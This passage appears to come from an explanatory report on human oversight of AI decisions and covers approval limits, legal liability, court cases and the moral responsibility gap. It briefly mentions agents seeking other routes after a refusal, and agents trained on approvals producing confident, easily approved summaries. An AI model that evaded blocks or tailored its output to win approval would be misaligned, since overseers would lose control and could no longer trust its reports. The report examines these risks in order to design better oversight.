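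The paper recommends using several measures together, because breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when a reviewer is too tired to judge well. It also aims to prevent a harmful cycle in which developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users may then teach the agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. As a position paper, it doesn't show how much the combination would help or what it would cost. A company that adopted everything in the table might also lose much of the time it hoped to save by using an agent.

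### Setting limits in advance

Breaks won't help reviewers if an agent acts faster than a person can read. An organisation can then use what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends deciding where to require approval based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, works roughly this way. By default, its agents can freely read logs and change files in the user's own project, but they must ask before making riskier changes elsewhere or submitting any workflow.

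Limits set in advance work only if people decide something when they set them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. People who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of these seven. People who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action blocked about 40%.

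The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which put off the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when the assistant asked. "Never" rules automatically blocked another 31. The experiment shows that a settings page isn't a safeguard if everyone chooses "ask". Yan later assigned extra participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, and the experiment doesn't show why that group approved more.

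The 60% is also far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were unwanted, and each request described the action's effect in plain language, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. An organisation that wants people to catch harmful actions should therefore send them fewer requests and describe the consequences clearly.

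Technical limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions, as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents may also look for another route after a refusal. A rule that protects the backup folder from any change is therefore stronger than one that forbids a particular delete command.

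The *Singapore Consensus* would relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But even if an agent completes 300 actions without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would make about ten serious errors daily. For an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records, 300 successes would be a weak reason to stop requiring approval.

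## Who is legally liable when a reviewed decision causes harm

When a reviewer approves a harmful output, the person harmed can usually consider suing more than one party. The reviewer made the final decision, the employer set the working conditions, and the provider built the system. Different legal tests apply to each, so a claim may succeed against one and fail against another on the same facts.

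Two invented cases show the differences. At the bank, the officer confirms a mistaken loan refusal, and the applicant loses a 12,000-euro deposit on a flat because of it. At a hospital, an AI system misses a bleed on a brain scan, a radiologist signs the report, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

| Defendant | Basis of liability | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
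| Reviewer | Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, and harm that the carelessness caused |
| Reviewer, in a criminal court | Criminal negligence or recklessness | A gross departure from reasonable conduct; for recklessness, also that the reviewer knew of the risk |
| Employer | Liability for staff | That an employee committed a civil wrong in the course of the job |
| Employer | Its own negligence | Careless staffing, training or equipment that caused the harm |
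| Deployer | Breach of statutory duty | A broken rule that gives individuals a claim, and damage from the breach |
| Provider | Defective product | A defect, damage of a kind the law covers, and a causal link, but no carelessness |

The details vary by country, and the employer and the deployer are usually the same organisation.

### The reviewer and the employer

The radiologist clearly owes the patient a duty of care. It is less clear that the bank's officer owes one to the loan applicant, because courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and a bank generally has no duty to lend. The applicant would probably do better with a claim under data protection or discrimination law.

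To decide whether someone was careless, courts ask what a reasonable person in that position would have done. American courts sometimes use a formula from the judge Learned Hand, which Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to human oversight. A party is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a second reader costs the hospital 20 euros per scan and would prevent one missed bleed in every 10,000 scans, each with a loss of 500,000 euros. P × L is then 50 euros, so the hospital is careless if it doesn't provide one. The radiologist can't hire anyone. They could spend longer on each scan, but if this takes time from the next patient, the burden includes the added risk to that patient. The formula could therefore find the hospital careless and the radiologist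 not.

Htin argues that the burden of verifying an AI system's output approaches infinity when the system detects patterns too subtle for human vision. That may be true of checking by eye, but a doctor can often order another test instead, and a court can estimate what that test would cost.

An employer is liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Patients therefore usually sue the hospital, which has more money and insurance. The employee may still have to pay. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed an employer's insurer to recover the damages from an employee who had driven carelessly, although employers seldom try this.

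An employer is liable for its staff's actions only if an employee did something wrong. If the radiologist read the scan as well as anyone could in the time available, the patient has to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example in how many scans it assigned. That would require evidence about staffing and workload as well as the missed bleed.

### The deployer's statutory duties

The GDPR gives people a right to compensation if a breach of its rules causes them damage, including distress as well as financial loss. The organisation that controls the data avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. This gives the bank's applicant a better claim than negligence does. If the officer never opened the file, the refusal was probably a solely automated decision, and the bank broke the law unless one of the exceptions applied.

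The applicant must still show that the breach caused the loss. The bank could argue that its officer catches only 30% of wrong refusals even when reading the files, so a proper review probably wouldn't have helped. A bank with a worse reviewer would then have a better defence. A court could avoid this result by asking what a competent reviewer with enough time would have decided, and a planted-error test could help answer that.

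The AI Act imposes duties on deployers but gives injured people no right to damages. National law determines whether someone can sue over a breach, and courts have not yet settled how far the oversight duties support such claims.

### The provider of a defective system

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly includes software. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, even when they supply the software through the cloud. A hospital that develops a system for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

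A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, so the patient could argue that the provider should have expected tired radiologists to trust a screen that marks scans "clear".

The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several rules make this easier:

- If the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider refuses, the court presumes a defect.
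- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act's oversight requirements might qualify, though no court has yet decided this.
- If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that what it presumes is likely.

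The presumption about complexity requires claimants to show likelihood as well as excessive difficulty. Htin describes it as if difficulty were enough, which makes it sound considerably more favorable to claimants than it is. The provider can also rebut any of these presumptions.

The Directive favours victims when a reviewer is careless, because a manufacturer's liability to the injured person doesn't fall when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If a defective system and a careless radiologist both harm a patient, the provider owes the patient full compensation and can try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. A court may reduce the award only if the injured person, or someone for whom they are responsible, was at fault. A driver who was supposed to supervise a car and was injured when it crashed could therefore lose compensation that a pedestrian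 would get in full.

The bank's applicant can't claim compensation under the Directive for a refused loan alone. The Directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that the person doesn't use professionally. Even if the patient and the applicant both encountered a defective AI system and a reviewer who missed its error, only the patient can sue the system's provider under the Directive.

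### Which countries have adopted the new rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December, so the old rules still apply to a scanner that the hospital installed in 2025.

In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished implementing the directive (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished too. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), its act appeared in the federal law gazette on 27 October and lets courts order third parties, not just the defendant, to disclose evidence. A patient who sues only the software company might therefore be able to get records from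 the hospital. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although the government said it would meet the deadline.

If a country is late in implementing the Directive, its courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. But a patient generally can't enforce an unimplemented directive directly against a private company. National laws may differ even when they are passed on time. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and it isn't clear that the Directive permits this.

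The UK is considering a similar change. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500 expects the Commission's final report in late 2027.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have changed

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Micallef Grimaud (2026) reports in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, which leaves most questions of AI liability to national law.

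The withdrawal matters less for reviewed decisions than one might expect, because the proposal's introductory text excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a human then assessed it and acted. The Commission reasoned that people can trace the damage to the human in such cases, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. The bank's Setup B would probably have fallen outside the directive. The Commission's reasoning overlooks automation bias, because knowing who clicked "refuse" doesn't show how far the score led them to do it.

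Italy has created some of the missing rules itself. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes Legislative Decree 160 of 2026, in force since 30 September. The decree gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the defendant's liability insurer. It also criminalises omitting mandatory human oversight measures for a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or public safety. Prosecutors could therefore pursue an organisation for failing to set up oversight, as well as a reviewer for failing to carry it out.

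### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

The test driver in the Tempe crash faced criminal charges, but Uber did not. In 2020, prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, which in Arizona requires a gross failure to notice a serious risk of causing death. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, meaning she had recklessly exposed another person to a substantial risk of death or injury. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

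A prosecutor from another Arizona county decided whether to charge Uber, because the local prosecutor's office had worked with the company on a road safety campaign. In March 2019, she announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Her letter didn't explain the conclusion in detail. One likely obstacle is that prosecutors often have to connect a company's crime to its directors or senior managers, which is much harder than presenting evidence that a driver watched television. Uber also couldn't have violated an approval process for its self-driving tests, because Arizona had none. The accident investigators published their criticism of Uber's safety culture eight months after her decision.

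As Htin notes, Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. It did so within two weeks of the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test on the state's public roads. Chiodo and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they claim that the law failed to hold Uber accountable "in any way or form" and that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver. However, the settlement was confidential, and it meant that no court had to decide whether Uber had been negligent or whether a company may put one person in such a car with so little supervision.

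The case also fits poorly with their argument against blaming reviewers. They make an exception for people who were malicious or seriously negligent, and streaming a television programme while supervising a test car could well be serious negligence. Even then, they hold designers responsible for building in safeguards. On that view, the driver's conviction can be fair, but it is unjust that nobody tested Uber's conduct in the same way.

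### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

A Florida case divided the blame between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

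In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the award against Tesla was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The first two sums are Tesla's share of about $129 million in total losses, because defendants in Florida generally pay only for their own percentage of fault.

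The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs argued the car lacked: geofencing to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check whether the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Geofencing would have limited where a distractible driver had to supervise the system, and the camera would have checked whether he was doing so. The plaintiffs were therefore treating poor conditions for human oversight as a product defect.

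To decide whether a product is defective, Florida courts ask whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect and whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that neither test supports the verdict, because these features weren't standard in 2019 and McGee had overridden the car's assistance by pressing the accelerator. It adds that braking for hazards beside the road could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions, and that everyone knows drivers must watch the road.

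The plaintiffs dispute what McGee could have been expected to know. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports their argument that the jury heard enough evidence to find he was misled about Autopilot's safety. A driver can know he should watch the road and still believe the car will stop if he looks away for a moment. A general warning to stay alert might not correct that belief.

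The verdict isn't final. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states want the court to reverse the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would lower the total from $243 million to about $170 million. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside on 9 November 2026.

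Under the EU's new rules, McGee's fault wouldn't reduce what Tesla owed the victims. If a court found the car defective and accepted the same losses, Tesla would owe the full $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, and could then try to recover some of it from McGee. European courts usually award much smaller sums, and the Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

### Lawyers who signed invented cases

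In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague signed and filed a document citing them without checking whether they existed. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure the accuracy of what they file.

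It made no difference that the colleague hadn't used ChatGPT himself, because his signature certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry. The lawyers also defended the invented cases after the court questioned them, which was important to the judge's finding of bad faith.

The fine was a sanction for misleading the court, not compensation for a client, so the ruling doesn't establish when a professional owes damages. Lawyers are also unusually well placed as reviewers, because they can look up a case in minutes, can refuse to sign and have a clear professional duty to check. Applying the same standard to the bank's officer would require 500 such checks a day.

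### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the AI

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI use affects people's view of a reviewer's mistake. American adults read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers varied only what the description said about AI.

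| Version | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist didn't | 72.9% | 78.7% |

People judged the radiologist's mistake more harshly when the AI had found the problem. They didn't judge the radiologist much more leniently when the AI had made the same mistake, since the differences between the first two rows weren't statistically significant.

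A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued therefore has a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when they seem wrong. If the warning is false, the patient may have an unnecessary test, but if the radiologist dismisses a correct warning, the patient can use the log as evidence. This could lead reviewers to miss fewer dangerous problems but raise more false alarms, whether or not that is the better balance.

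Other versions of the story included the system's error rates, for example that half of its warnings were false. This tended to help the radiologist, which suggests that the defence should explain how often a reasonable doctor has to dismiss the AI's warnings. But the participants read a short description by themselves. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, see the scans and discuss the case together, so the size of the effect at trial could be quite different.

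### Moving liability away from the person in the car

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") generally commits no offence through the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how the car drives. A 2018 law makes the car's insurer compensate victims and then lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible.

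The user-in-charge still has some duties, such as having insurance and taking over when the car signals them to with enough notice. But the Act doesn't require them to notice a danger that the car has failed to detect.

This protection applies only to self-driving features, and a feature qualifies as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both needed someone to do this, so neither driver would have had the immunity. The Act therefore leaves human supervisors under the ordinary liability rules, even in the hardest cases, where a company relies on someone to watch a nearly reliable system. The government planned to have the full self-driving framework in force in the second half of 2027.

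Under an equivalent law for banks, a bank could either take full responsibility for its automated decisions or give its officers the means to review them properly. It couldn't automate the work and still name an officer as the person who decided.

### Whether explainability makes responsibility harder to assign

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction partly because it reveals more of the process, but they claim it brings an "unavoidable" trade-off. Investigators can easily identify the human's contribution in an endpoint action, but after a long exchange it is harder to tell which question or answer led to the harm. They doubt that logs would solve this, because the human's answers change what the machine does next, and its questions change how the human sees the case.

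In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) make a related argument about military teams of humans and machines. They argue that liability will depend on the details of the interaction, and that two-way communication between human and machine makes it hard to attribute a decision to either. In one of their hypothetical cases, a pilot attacks a convoy of refugees because sensor drones have identified it as a military target.

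The bank can test the claim on Setup C. Suppose the officer wrongly answers that the applicant's job isn't secure, then wrongly answers that the applicant couldn't keep paying through a few months without work, and the system refuses the loan. If the bank has saved the answers and that version of the software, it can rerun the case with different answers.

If the officer had said that the job was secure, the system would have granted either the full loan or half of it, depending on the next answer. If the officer had corrected only the second answer, the system would have granted half. The refusal therefore required both mistakes. With two questions per case, there are only four complete paths, so the bank can quickly run them all.

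Setup B leaves less evidence. The log contains only a score and a click, and rerunning the case cannot establish whether the officer would have approved the loan without seeing the score. The log shows who acted last, but not how much the system influenced them. The supposed advantage of having a person take the final action comes partly from investigators' tendency to stop once they have identified that person.

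Replay is harder when the system's output varies by chance, as a language model's often does, because the bank would have to run each version many times. Suppose the system refuses the applicant in 80 of 100 reruns with the officer's wrong answer and in 30 of 100 with the correct one. If the wrong answer never prevents a refusal, it caused at least 50 of the 80 refusals, or 62.5%. That would satisfy a civil court that requires causation to be more likely than not, if the court accepts this kind of statistical evidence.

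A changed answer can also lead to a question that the officer never saw. In the example, investigators can be sure that a correct answer about job security would have prevented the refusal, but they can't tell whether the applicant would have got the full loan or half. With twenty questions, they might have to guess most of the exchange that would have followed.

Replay also can't show why the officer gave a wrong answer. An earlier question may have suggested that the applicant was unreliable, and the officer can't answer again as if they had never read it. Testing other officers would show how the question affects people on average, but not how it affected this officer.

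The trade-off is therefore real for long exchanges, but it can be avoided. A short exchange with saved versions and complete logs can reveal more than a single click and also be easier to analyse. But deployers would have to keep the evidence for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs, because a person has three years to bring a product liability claim after discovering the damage, the defect and who is liable. A bank that deleted its logs after seven months could meet the minimum and still make replay impossible.

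### The remedy from the asbestos cases

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that when nobody can prove which contribution caused the harm, courts could learn from British cases on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos. Medical science couldn't show whose asbestos had caused the disease, so under the ordinary rule the workers would have lost against every employer. The House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that an employer had materially increased the risk.

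*Barker v Corus* (2006) limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. An employer responsible for 30% of the exposure owed 30% of the damages, and if another employer had gone bankrupt, the victim lost that employer's share. Parliament changed this for mesothelioma a few months later. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a victim can recover the full damages from any responsible employer, who can then claim contributions from the others.

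Chiodo and colleagues would apply the idea to anyone who materially increased the risk that a human-in-the-loop setup would fail, for example by overworking the reviewer, neglecting training or using extremely biased training data. Technology companies would then have to share the cost instead of leaving it to the reviewer.

### Dividing the applicant's loss in Setup C

Suppose the bank's applicant can claim the lost 12,000 euros, and replay has shown that the officer's wrong answers caused the refusal. The software company had worded the questions ambiguously, and the bank had allowed too little time. The officer did as well as most people would have. A court-appointed expert estimates the effect of each problem by having other officers assess similar creditworthy applicants under four conditions. All the figures are invented.

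| | Enough time | Too little time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear questions | 1% wrongly refused | 2% wrongly refused |
| Ambiguous questions | 4% wrongly refused | 8% wrongly refused |

The two problems together raise the rate from 1% to 8%. The ambiguous questions add 3 percentage points when officers have enough time and 6 when they don't, or 4.5 on average. The time limit adds 1 point with clear questions and 4 with ambiguous ones, or 2.5 on average. Of the 8%, the expert therefore attributes 4.5 points to the software company, 2.5 to the bank and 1 to ordinary mistakes that are nobody's fault.

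The choice of legal rule then determines who pays.

| Rule | Software company | Bank | Applicant's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof that a cause was more likely than not | €12,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Shares of the risk, as in *Barker* | €6,750 | €3,750 | €1,500 |
| Full recovery, as under the Compensation Act | €7,714 after contributions | €4,286 after contributions | €0 |

Clear questions would have reduced the rate from 8% to 2%, so the ambiguous wording probably caused the refusal. More time would have reduced it only to 4%, so the chance that the time limit caused the refusal is exactly half. The ordinary rule requires a cause to be more likely than not, so the bank pays nothing. Under the Compensation Act's approach, the applicant could demand the full 12,000 euros from either company. The table shows the result after the companies settle with each other.

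The shares are less precise than they look. The software company's share under *Barker* would be 4,500 euros if the expert first counted the effect of the ambiguous wording and then added the time limit, but 9,000 euros in the opposite order. Averaging the two is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the facts requires it. The expert would also need roughly 550 files under each condition to have even an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 8% from one of 4%, which would cost far more than the applicant lost.

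In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), however, the House of Lords refused to hold a hospital liable merely because it had added a risk. A premature baby became blind after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have caused the blindness. The judges in *Fairchild* accepted that result, and *Barker* limited the *Fairchild* exception to causes that work in the same way, as asbestos from different employers does. An ambiguous question, a tired officer and biased training data cause harm in different ways, so a court could easily decide that a failed review is more like *Wilsher* than *Fairchild*.

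The exception also exists because proof was impossible. If the bank can replay the case and find the cause, the applicant doesn't need a special rule. If replay is impossible only because the bank deleted its logs, a presumption against the bank would be a simpler remedy. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that academics have criticised the asbestos decisions for relying on public policy instead of legal principle, but reply that preventing companies from using reviewers as scapegoats is an equally strong policy reason. But asbestos victims were dying of a disease that their employers' carelessness had probably caused, and a court might feel less urgency about a lost deposit.

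The remedy might not protect the reviewer. A tired radiologist who carelessly glances at a scan also materially increases the risk, so the patient could sue the radiologist along with the hospital and the software company. If any of them can be held liable for the full amount, a self-employed radiologist could owe all of it when the software company is bankrupt. To prevent this, a court or legislature would have to limit the reviewer's share, for example to the harm they could have prevented with the time and information they had.

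## Who is morally responsible

Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Moral blame requires more, because blaming people means resenting or condemning them for what they did. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) states the usual conditions for fair blame. The person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives based on those facts. Philosophers usually call these conditions knowledge and control.

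Ignorance isn't always an excuse. If a doctor doesn't know about a patient's allergy because she never asked, she is still to blame for the reaction, since she could easily have found out.

### Blame and other kinds of responsibility

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility: blame, the duty to explain one's actions to others, the duty of public bodies to explain theirs to the public, and "active responsibility", which includes the duty to prevent future harm. It treats compensation mainly as one purpose of blame. But people can have a duty to repair harm without deserving blame. For example, someone who slips on ice and breaks a neighbour's window may have a duty to replace it.

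Suppose the invented bank wrongly refuses an applicant because of a false entry in an official register that nobody could have detected. Nobody at the bank is to blame, but the officer should still explain the refusal, the bank should reconsider the loan, and someone should find out how to catch such entries in future.

### Whether the officer is to blame

In Setup B, the officer approves a wrongful refusal after 57.6 seconds. The argument for blaming the officer has four premises:

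1. The officer confirmed a refusal that was wrong and harmed the applicant.
2. The officer could have known that it was wrong.
3. The officer could have approved the loan instead.
4. The officer accepted the role freely.

The first premise is true. The officer is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense and so can't claim that the refusal would have gone out anyway.

Whether the officer could have known depends on how the system presented the file. If the screen showed an income of 1,400 euros beside a payslip for 2,400, a few seconds would have been enough to notice the discrepancy. If it showed only a score and the decisive payslip was on page nine, the officer probably couldn't have found it in time.

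The officer may still know that some of the refusals are wrong. At three minutes per file, the officer must leave 340 of the day's files unread, and these contain about 17 errors on average. But knowing this doesn't help the officer find them. The system is right 95% of the time, so overriding a decision without reading the file would usually make things worse.

The third premise is true of each file but not of all of them together. The officer had the power to approve this loan and could have spent three minutes on this file. But that would have used up the time for two others, whose applicants could then have made the same complaint. The officer can fairly be expected to choose sensibly which files to read, for example by starting with refusals close to the threshold. An officer who reads the easiest files first, or spends the afternoon on the phone instead of reading files, has a much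 weaker excuse.

The fourth premise matters because people can be responsible for getting into a situation where they can't act well. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is to blame for deciding to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, apply this to pilots, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips the check and later can't avoid a collision, the responsibility traces back to the skipped check. But pilots also have to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if an engineer or inspector was careless, that person may be responsible instead.

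An officer who accepted 500 files a day, knew that this was too many and never told anyone shares some of the blame for a missed error. An officer whose workload rose from 100 files to 500 after years in the job had less choice about accepting the load. Resigning is a lot to ask of someone with rent to pay, but it is reasonable to expect them to report the problem. If the officer did report it, chose sensibly which files to check and had no time to find the error, the argument for blaming them fails.

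### The manager and the provider

The manager who set the workload didn't decide this application, but has a weaker excuse than the officer. The manager could have calculated that reviewing 500 files in eight hours leaves less than a minute for each, and could have timed a few reviews to learn that a proper one takes three minutes. The manager could therefore have known that some applicants would suffer, though not which ones. That is enough for blame if there was a reasonable alternative. Sending the officer only the files most in need of review was such an alternative, and would have prevented 72 wrong decisions a month at no extra staff cost.

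If head office had fixed the budget and forbidden any change to the process, much of the blame moves to head office, although the manager should still have objected. Saying that it was the officer's job to catch errors is a poor defence for the manager, because the workload made it predictable that the officer would miss them.

In a well-known thought experiment, a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. An overworked officer is in a far less terrible position, but also has to choose who will lose out, because someone else has ruled out the better options.

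The provider promised the bank that a human would catch the system's errors. It could have checked this by testing reviewers with planted errors at a realistic pace. It didn't control the bank's workload, but it controlled the screen, the instructions and its own sales claims. If it made the promise without any evidence, it is to blame for that even if the bank was careless too. If it stated clearly that reviewers need three minutes per file and the bank ignored this, the provider has a good excuse.

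Chiodo and colleagues warn of a two-way deferral in which people rely too much on the machine while its designers rely too much on people for safety. At the bank, the officer may assume the provider tested the score, and the provider may assume the officer will check it.

Damages have to add up to the applicant's loss, but blame has no fixed total, so finding that the manager was careless doesn't reduce the blame on a careless officer. The table shows a plausible result if the officer had no time to open the file, the manager knew how long a review takes, and the provider never tested its promise.

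| | Blame | Duty to explain | Duty to repair | Duty for the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Little or none | Say what they did and didn't check | Pass the case on for a new decision | Report the workload |
| Manager | Substantial | Say why the bank allowed so little time | Have the bank reopen the case and compensate the applicant | Cut the workload or select files |
| Provider | Substantial | Say what the system used and what the promise rested on | Contribute if the design or promise misled the bank | Test the screen with real reviewers |

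### The responsibility gap

In these examples, somebody could have done better. Matthias was concerned instead with harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. He argued that such harm would become common with machines that keep learning while in use, because their programmers can no longer predict or control what the machines do.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer installed a suitable learning method, but the lift has since changed its own settings in response to its users. It has to try things out to learn, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias concluded that the manufacturer can't fairly be blamed for this delay. He called such cases the responsibility gap.

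In a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias rejected the idea of filling the responsibility gap by having an expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. He called this the trivial solution and objected that the machine was meant for places without an expert. If every machine could have one, he argued, nobody would need the machine.

That goes too far, since a machine can still make an expert faster or more accurate. But the bank has a similar problem. Spending three minutes on each of the 10,000 applications would take 500 hours a month, the work of a little over three officers. Using one officer saves money, but that officer often can't meet the knowledge condition. The bank would have to give up much of the saving to employ reviewers it could fairly hold responsible for every file.

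Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced responsibility gaps before learning machines did, because many people can each contribute a little to a harm that none of them could foresee. In their view, AI adds to this problem and makes it more visible. A bank could therefore have a responsibility gap even if its scoring model never changes after installation.

### Three replies to the gap

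Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) lists Tigard among them. Their basic argument is that the people who chose to build and use the machine are responsible for the results. Matthias partly agreed. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings, but he didn't think statistics about how well lifts usually perform could settle who is responsible for a particular error.

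This is the main point of disagreement. People blame those who knowingly impose an unreasonable risk, even when nobody could predict the victim. A factory owner who removes a guard from a machine is to blame for the resulting injury, whichever worker is hurt. On this view, the bank's manager is responsible for careless errors of a predictable kind, even without foreseeing this particular refusal.

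The reply doesn't work as well when everyone has taken reasonable care. The bank's redesigned process, with two officers and selected files, still leaves 390 wrong decisions a month. Somebody started that process, but that isn't enough to blame them. Calderonio imagines an automated car factory that runs only when a person presses a button. The robots find that a part is missing and improvise a replacement. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, but accepts that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button fully responsible. The example makes it implausible to blame the robots, but doesn't show that a human must be to blame instead.

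Another reply is that someone can fill the gap by taking on responsibility in advance. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result. Similarly, a bank director could announce that the bank will answer for every decision its system makes. That promise could create a duty to repair the harm, and it would give wrongly refused applicants someone to turn to for reasons and compensation. But it wouldn't make the director blameworthy for an error that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

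The person who takes responsibility also has to understand what they are accepting. Roorda proposes that military commanders could keep control of autonomous weapons by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that a commander may be unable to judge everything this requires, including whether the weapon can obey the laws of war in that place and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. Similarly, a director who has never seen the bank's error figures may not understand what they are taking responsibility for.

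It may also be best to accept some gaps in responsibility. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. The example shows that blameless harm isn't new, though Matthias wasn't proposing this as the answer for learning machines.

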